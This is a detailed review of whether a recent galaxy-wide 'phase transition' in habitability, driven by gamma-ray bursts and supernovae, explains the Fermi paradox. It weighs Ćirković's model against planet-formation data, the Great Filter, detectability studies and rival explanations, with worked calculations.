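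Studies disagree about whether radiation made the galaxy less habitable in the past. Tsvi Piran and Raul Jimenez suggested in 2014 that early gamma-ray bursts could have prevented life, while papers from 2015 and 2016 argued that conditions in galaxies like ours were no harsher then than now. Models also disagree about the effect of supernovae near the galactic centre. Some treat the region as sterile early on, while others treat it as the best place to look for intelligence.

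Their alternative makes N depend on the type of star, s, as well as the time since the galaxy formed, t. No civilizations exist around a type of star until a time t_evo has passed. After that, the maximum number is

N(s,t) = 0.2 · R∗(s) · fl · fi · fc · Lmax(s)

where 0.2 is the number of habitable planets per star and Lmax is the limit that the star's stable phase sets on a civilization's lifetime. They consider two possibilities for t_evo. Under equal evolutionary time, intelligence takes 4 billion years everywhere. Under proportional evolutionary time, it takes half the star's stable lifetime, as it roughly did on Earth. The table gives their values, with times in billions of years. G stars are like the Sun, F stars are hotter, and K and M stars are cooler and smaller.

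| Star type | Stars formed per year | Stable lifetime | t_evo, equal | Lmax, equal | t_evo and Lmax, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| G | 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| K | 2.2 | 30 | 4 | 26 | 15 |
| M | 10.5 | 100 | 4 | 96 | 50 |

If civilizations take the same time to appear around every type of star, most civilizations today should be around M stars, the most numerous type. If that time is proportional to the star's lifetime, the 13-billion-year-old galaxy is still too young for any to have appeared around K or M stars, so Sun-like stars are the best targets for searches. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu prefer the second hypothesis, partly because it explains why nobody has detected signals from the many M stars nearby.

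The equal-time figures repeat a fault that Ćirković criticized, because they include lifetimes longer than the age of the galaxy. If every habitable planet produces a civilization, the formula gives about 200 billion around M stars, but only about 19 billion could have arisen in the 9 billion years available (calculated here). M stars still rank first after this correction. The proportional version is less well supported because it generalizes from Earth alone. It also assumes that the time evolution takes is proportional to the star's lifetime, a connection Carter saw no reason to expect.

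Both versions contain sudden changes, but those for Sun-like stars come 4 or 5 billion years after the galaxy formed. Neither version has anything like a jump within the last billion years.

### Old planets and the build-up of metals

Later surveys suggest that Kepler-444 is not an anomaly. *Planets Across Space and Time (PAST). VI* (2025) estimates that the oldest of three groups of systems with small, hot planets is about 9.5 billion years old. *Insights into Planet Formation from the Ages, Masses, and Elemental Abundances* (2025) compares stars with known planets to similar stars without known planets. Planets are generally more common around metal-rich stars, but among metal-poor stars the iron content makes little difference, so small planets do not require high metallicity.

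Metals still affect how many planets form. *The New Generation Planetary Population Synthesis (NGPPS) VIII* (2025) reports on a simulated population of 2,948 small planets in 850 systems. In the simulation, small planets become more common as metallicity rises to about 1.3 times the Sun's value. Above that, they become less common, largely because bigger planets disturb their orbits. Lineweaver assumed a similar rise and fall in 2001, but he also assumed near-certain destruction of small planets at high metallicity, which the simulation does not show.

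Counting planets by the age of their star gives similar results. Studies reviewed in *Exoplanet Occurrence Rate with Age for FGK Stars in Kepler* (2025) found more close-in planets of one to two Earth radii in the galaxy's young thin disc than in its old thick disc. Another study found that planets were less common around older stars, and that the difference shrank but did not disappear after corrections for the stars' mass and metallicity. Some of the difference may be due to planets lost since they formed. The planets counted also orbit much closer to their stars than Earth does to the Sun, so they are an imperfect guide to habitable ones. Within these limits, the results indicate a gradual increase in planet formation that began very early, with no sign of a date, recent or otherwise, before which the galaxy lacked rocky planets.

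### Radiation hazards in the Milky Way

A recent sudden change would therefore have to come from radiation and would need a Q near 1. In 2007, Vukotić and Ćirković could cite a calculation that a burst kills complex life up to about 46,000 light-years away, a range that covers most of the galaxy's habitable region. Schleicher and Bovino assume a range of about 10,000 light-years, covering 1 per cent of the galactic disc. With Q at 0.01, a burst might affect neighbouring planets together, but not the whole galaxy.

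Their model comes closest to fully replacing Ćirković's step. Habitable planets form and then develop simple life, land animals and civilizations, at average rates based on Earth's history. Gamma-ray bursts, supernovae and radiation from the galaxy's central black hole set some planets back. These hazards are worst early on, but the number of civilizations still grows steadily, with no jump. Removing the hazards roughly triples the present number of civilizations, and making them ten times stronger cuts it to about a tenth. Supernovae matter more than bursts, which reach further but are much rarer.

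The danger also varies by location. According to *Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context* (2025), long gamma-ray bursts are far less frequent where metallicity exceeds about a third of the Sun's value. As metals built up, the metal-poor outskirts gradually became more dangerous relative to the inner galaxy. *Shaping Galactic Habitability* (2025) similarly describes the most promising region in Lineweaver's 2004 map as a slowly widening ring about 26,000 light-years from the galactic centre.

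Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026), in *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy*, re-examined the risk that Piran and Jimenez had calculated. At Earth's distance from the galactic centre, there is about a 50 per cent chance in any 500 million years of a burst strong enough to destroy some 90 per cent of the ozone layer. But this harms only life that depends on ozone. Our ancestors lived in water until about 350 million years ago, and for much of the time since then they were nocturnal or lived in burrows. Sade and colleagues estimate that our ancestors were vulnerable to ozone loss for only 100 to 200 million of the past 540 million years.

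They also expect evolution to recover from such a burst within about 100 million years, so bursts would stall the development of land-based intelligence only if they came more often than every 100 to 200 million years. Bursts are that frequent towards the galactic centre but not here. Judging the danger by the habits of one successful lineage probably understates it, because other lineages spent more time in the sun. But the recovery estimate does not depend on those habits, and is close to the 200 million years that Annis used.

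Their figures give the risk by location, but they can also be used to estimate roughly when the risk fell. They infer one burst every 570 million years at Earth's position. If that is the present rate and tγ is 5 billion years, the interval between bursts rose past 100 million years almost 9 billion years ago and past 200 million about 5 billion years ago. With Annis's faster decline, the dates are about 4.3 and 2.6 billion years ago (calculated here). Bursts may once have held back complex life in our part of the galaxy, but on these numbers they stopped doing so long before the last billion years.

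Barnes, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood*, reached a similar conclusion from simulations of galaxy formation that include supernovae, bursts, passing stars and quasars. The hazards are greatest in the first one or two billion years of a galaxy's life. In the present Milky Way, only about one star in a thousand would have experienced an event that wiped out all life on its planets, a figure that has changed little since the Sun formed. Their threshold was a million times the radiation needed to strip most of the ozone, so they did not directly test Annis's less destructive resets. The timing is still relevant because weaker and stronger explosions come from the same stars.

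Barnes and colleagues also calculated how quickly galaxies accumulate time without such catastrophes on habitable planets. For galaxies of the Milky Way's mass, the rate seems to have peaked about a billion years ago, although the results are noisy. If so, conditions have worsened slightly since then, whereas Ćirković's example assumes a recent improvement.

The evidence therefore favours a gradual improvement, most of it early, over a recent galaxy-wide jump. This evidence covers only planets and radiation, and Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu accept that one of the biological fractions could have changed abruptly later. But without a hazard that planets share, it is hard to see why life on separate worlds would have changed at the same time.

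## What the argument means for the Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

Tipler assumed that the probabilities in the Drake equation do not vary rapidly with the galaxy's age. If he is right, some civilization probably arose hundreds of millions of years before ours and has had time to fill the galaxy. If the probabilities instead changed sharply in a recent phase transition, no civilization would have had that head start.

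In *Cosmic Irony*, an essay from about the same time as the 2004 paper, Ćirković explains that if the argument is right, technological species began to appear on many planets only recently, and none has yet had time to reach us. On this view the silence is temporary, because some of the new societies will expand.

Ćirković concludes that SETI is worthwhile because other civilizations probably exist now. He also concludes that they should be about our age, because the last catastrophe reset the development of life everywhere, so we need not worry about talking to societies a billion years ahead of us. This second conclusion weakens his first criticism of the Drake equation, which relied on most civilizations being far older than ours.

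Ćirković also prefers this explanation because it doesn't depend on what aliens want. In the preprint, he mentions only one other consistent way to explain the silence without making Earth special, the "interdict hypothesis", in which established civilizations leave young ones alone. He ranks it lower because it relies on sociology. In *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković (2009) adds that a good solution should need few independent causes. If nuclear war explains the silence, every civilization has to destroy itself separately, whereas a single gamma-ray burst could set back life on many planets.

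### Testing the explanation with Ćirković's numbers

In Ćirković's worked example, conditions improved suddenly a billion years ago, and civilizations have since appeared at a rate of 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or one every 2,200 years, for a total of 450,000. The table, calculated for this report, shows how many of them are old enough to have filled the galaxy by now, for different colonization times.

| Colonization time | Civilizations old enough to have filled the galaxy |
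|---|---|
| 2 million years | 449,100 |
| 100 million years | 405,000 |
| 500 million years | 225,000 |
| 1 billion years | 0 |

The example therefore explains the silence only if colonization is very slow. Ćirković designed it to show an error in N, and he notes that a later transition would resolve the Fermi paradox better. The first civilization would appear only about 2,200 years after the transition, so to explain the silence, the transition must have come within roughly one colonization time of today. Ćirković usually puts that time at 1 to 100 million years, although he cites a diffusion model by William Newman and Carl Sagan that gives about a billion. If colonization takes that long, other civilizations could exist without having reached us yet.

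The evidence on planets and radiation doesn't point to such a recent change. At Annis's rate of decline, the average interval between bursts at Earth's distance from the galactic centre rose above 200 million years about 2.6 billion years ago. If intelligence then took another 200 million years to evolve, 2.4 billion years would remain, or 24 colonization times of 100 million years each (calculated here).

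The other way to rescue the explanation is to suppose that almost no civilizations expand. Fewer than one in 405,000 would have to do so for the expected number of colonizers to fall below one. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, point out that a mechanism that stops 99 per cent of civilizations would do little to explain the silence. Out of 405,000 civilizations, it would leave 4,050 that expand (calculated here). *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) proposes that no civilization can sustain exponential growth, a limit that might apply to all of them. That is more plausible than hundreds of thousands of separate decisions not to expand, but it would still have to hold almost without exception.

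The same numbers are evidence against the claim that other civilizations would be about our age. In the example, civilizations arose an average of 500 million years ago. Only 4 or 5 of the 450,000 arose in the past 10,000 years (calculated here). Those few could justify a search, but they are young because civilizations keep appearing, not because the transition synchronized them.

A more recent transition would not fully solve this problem. Explaining the Fermi paradox requires civilizations to have started within about 100 million years of each other. For them to be at a similar stage of technology, they may need to have started within a few thousand years of each other. If land life restarted everywhere 200 million years ago, two planets would produce civilizations within 10,000 years of each other only if evolution took the same time on both to within one part in 20,000 (calculated here).

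### The Great Filter

In a 1998 essay, the economist Robin Hanson listed the steps from lifeless matter to a civilization that spreads across space, including a suitable planetary system, the first reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life and animals that use tools. We have taken all of these steps but not the last, large-scale colonization. Since nobody seems to have colonized our part of the universe, Hanson argued that at least one step must be extremely improbable. He called the total improbability the Great Filter. If most of it lies behind us, we have been lucky and may have a long future, but if most of it lies ahead, civilizations like ours almost always fail to expand, perhaps because they destroy themselves.

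In a 2008 essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom hoped that Mars would turn out to be lifeless. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, the origin of life could hardly be the improbable step that acts as the filter. The filter would then have to come later, which makes it more likely to be ahead of us. The more complex the life, the worse the news, because it would rule out more of the early steps. The argument would not apply if life had travelled between Earth and Mars on a meteorite, since it would have started only once.

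A recent phase transition is a third possible explanation. If a barrier held back complex life everywhere until recently, a lack of time explains the silence without requiring an improbable step behind us or ahead of us.

If a filter behind us and a filter ahead are the only explanations and are equally likely at the start, each has a probability of 1/2. Adding the recent barrier as an equally likely third explanation reduces the probability of a filter ahead to 1/3. Now suppose that a filter behind us is equally likely to be the origin of life or some later step, and that we find simple life with an independent origin. Ruling out the origin of life as the filter raises the probability of a filter ahead from 1/2 to 2/3 with two explanations, but only from 1/3 to 2/5 with three (calculated here). Simple life elsewhere would therefore be less ominous with the recent barrier included, and the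 2008 version of the phase transition model predicts that such life is common.

Equal probabilities give the barrier more weight than the limited evidence for it justifies. If it starts with a probability of 1 in 20 and the other two explanations share the rest equally, the probability of a filter ahead falls only from 50 to 47.5 per cent (calculated here). If there was a recent barrier, the silence gives us no reason to expect a filter ahead, but nuclear war or some other danger could still end most civilizations.

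The date of the change is also crucial here. In Ćirković's example, 405,000 civilizations reached our stage at least 100 million years ago, and apparently none of them filled the galaxy. Unless colonization is very slow, this implies a strong filter ahead of us, though that filter could be a harmless preference for staying at home.

### Living at a special time

If the transition happened within the past 100 million years, we are living in the most recent 1 per cent of a 12-billion-year history. Ćirković accepts this consequence of his explanation. The obvious objection is that we should be suspicious of theories that put us at such an unusual moment.

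In *Cosmic Irony*, he replies that observers like us could not have found themselves at any other time. Before the transition, catastrophes destroyed complex life too often for intelligence to evolve. After it, the first civilizations would soon fill the galaxy, leaving no room for new ones, just as nobody expects a new stone-age society to arise in modern Europe. This report calculates that, at the birth rate in his example, up to 45,000 civilizations could arise during the 100 million years the first one needed to fill the galaxy, so we would share this special period with many others.

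The reply works if the theory is true, but it isn't evidence for the theory. Its claim about newcomers also requires civilizations to expand and prevent others from evolving. If almost none expand, new civilizations could keep appearing for billions of years.

In *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, Ćirković and Balbi (2019) challenge the basis of the objection by arguing that nobody can define a typical time. A typical place is easier to define because the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales, so we can compare our location with an average, but we have no such average for time. For example, stars will eventually stop forming, so the average rate of star formation over an endless future is zero, and any period with active star formation is exceptional by that standard. We also cannot assume that observers live only in such periods, since the smallest stars can shine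 for up to 10 trillion years and may have habitable planets.

They compare judging the present to be typical to leaving a football match at half-time because the score seems typical enough. They accept that we can ask whether a time is typical of a limited period, such as the era of star formation, if we know how conditions changed during that period.

This weakens the objection but doesn't support the phase transition theory, because being unable to call our time typical gives no reason to think it special. The objection also doesn't depend on an endless future. We can ask when civilizations would have arisen so far under each theory. If conditions improved gradually and early, our arriving now requires no special explanation.

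### What silence implies if births are not steady

When civilizations appear also affects what we can infer from failed searches. Balbi (2017), in *The Impact of the Temporal Distribution of Communicating Civilizations on their Detectability*, identifies N = bL as a case of Little's law, a result in queueing theory that requires steady conditions. Balbi's simulations replace the steady birth rate with different distributions of starting dates. A civilization counts as detectable if its last signal has not already passed Earth, so one that started long ago is detectable only if it kept transmitting for a long time.

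If a million civilizations have arisen at a steady rate within 1,000 light-years of us, they need to transmit for about 10,000 years on average for one to be detectable. Balbi finds that other distributions of starting dates give anywhere from 1,000 to 100 million years. The upper figure seems too high. In the most extreme case tested, starting dates cluster around 4 billion years ago with a standard deviation of a billion years. A direct calculation for this report gives about 7 million years for that case, which is still some 700 times the figure for a steady rate.

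A recent rise in the birth rate makes less difference than one might expect. *Undetected past contacts with technological species* estimates how many alien signals must have crossed Earth unnoticed since 1960 for there to be a 95 per cent chance that one is detectable now. With steady births and long-lived signals, the number is below one a year only if we can detect signals from at least 12,000 light-years away. A sudden jump in births reduces that distance to about 600 light-years, but only if it happened about 1,000 years ago. The slower changes expected from an astrophysical phase transition give nearly the same results as steady births.

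Tsumura counts the active civilizations within detection range of a given one, because even the right value of N would not settle whether civilizations are in contact. If an ideal survey of our surroundings found nothing, that number would probably be at most 2.75 near the Sun. Civilizations that all existed at once would need an average of 4.51 neighbours to form a large connected network, which is above that limit. Allowing for different starting dates lowers the requirement to 1.32 when detection ranges are short, so such a network could exist even if the survey found nothing. The requirement falls because each civilization overlaps in time with some that started earlier and others that start later, which doubles the number it can detect over its lifetime and links successive generations.

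Tsumura still assumes that civilizations arise at a steady rate. The estimate of how many civilizations any one of them can hear requires that rate to be steady only over a period comparable to their lifetimes. The network depends on a much longer history, so a phase transition could affect it.

In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) use a static equation to estimate an upper limit on the average lifespan of technological civilizations. They assume a million Earth-like habitable planets, each of which produces one such civilization during the 5 billion years in which it can support life. If the expected number of civilizations today is no more than one, their average lifespan is at most about 5,000 years.

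That limit is the average interval between births. A million civilizations in 5 billion years is an average of 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or one every 5,000 years. If the present rate were 12 times the historical average, as in Ćirković's example, the limit would fall to about 420 years. If it were a tenth of the average, the limit would rise to 50,000 years (calculated here). The silence does not strictly require even this limit because, as Rahvar and Rouhani acknowledge, several civilizations could coexist without noticing one another if they lasted less than about 100,000 years.

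### Rival explanations

Sandberg and colleagues explain the silence without appealing to change over time. They argue that the paradox comes from multiplying best guesses as though they were certain. In their toy example, nine factors each lie between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a one-in-a-billion chance of intelligent life per star, or 100 expected cases in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. An empty galaxy then seems practically impossible. But if each factor is equally likely to take any value in its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because several factors may be small at once.

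Their estimates for the real factors are far more uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how readily life begins. Their distribution for that rate has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The resulting mean for N is 27 million, but the probability that N is below 1 is 52 per cent. That probability rises to 99.6 per cent when they take into account that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy. The improbable step is then most likely the origin of life, which is behind us, so we can infer little about our own prospects from the silence.

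The factor of 12 in Ćirković's example hardly matters beside uncertainty on this scale. Sandberg and colleagues also considered whether gamma-ray bursts could link the fates of different planets, and found that this changed their results only modestly. However, their conclusion about our prospects depends on great uncertainty about the early steps. They say it could change if that uncertainty shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life with an independent origin could remove much of the uncertainty, and explanations based on timing would then become more important.

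Hanson and three colleagues proposed an explanation in 2021 that does depend on timing. They assume that intelligence requires several improbable evolutionary steps, so the chance that it has appeared rises steeply with time. Since some stars will last for trillions of years, most civilizations should arise long after ours. They explain our early arrival by supposing that expanding civilizations will soon occupy most of the universe and prevent later ones from evolving. This resembles Ćirković's reply about newcomers, but the rate at which civilizations appear rises smoothly, without requiring any catastrophes to stop. The expanding civilizations would be so rare that the nearest is probably in a distant galaxy. Kipping (2026) notes in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* that other researchers have challenged the assumption of improbable steps.

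Kipping uses a simpler model, in which self-spreading technology can start in any galaxy at a constant rate after a chosen date. Whatever it reaches stops producing observers like us. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the fraction of galaxies it has reached is 1 − e⁻ˣ, where

X = λT + (π/3) n λ u³ T⁴

Here λ is the rate at which such technology starts in each galaxy, T is the time since it first became possible, n is the number of galaxies per unit volume and u is the speed at which it spreads. T is raised to the fourth power because a longer period allows each wave to expand further in three dimensions and more waves to start.

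The starting date therefore matters a great deal. Kipping's full calculation includes the expansion of the universe and assumes a speed of one-tenth that of light. If the technology became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one galaxy in a million launching it would have been enough to fill half the universe by now. If it became possible at 7.3 billion years, the proportion would need to be one in 240,000. If it became possible only a billion years ago, as in Ćirković's example, the proportion would need to be about one in 500 (calculated here).

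This makes the earlier test harder to pass. If other galaxies resemble the one in Ćirković's example, each has produced 450,000 civilizations. Half the universe would then stay empty only if no more than about one civilization in 200 million launched such a wave (calculated here).

Our existence alone doesn't show that the universe is mostly empty, because we could only have evolved where the technology had not reached. Kipping finds that one disputed rule, which favours theories with more observers, works best with a universe about 63 per cent full. But that calculation takes the present date as given. The model leaves out the future history of stars, which we would need in order to ask why we live now and not much earlier or later.
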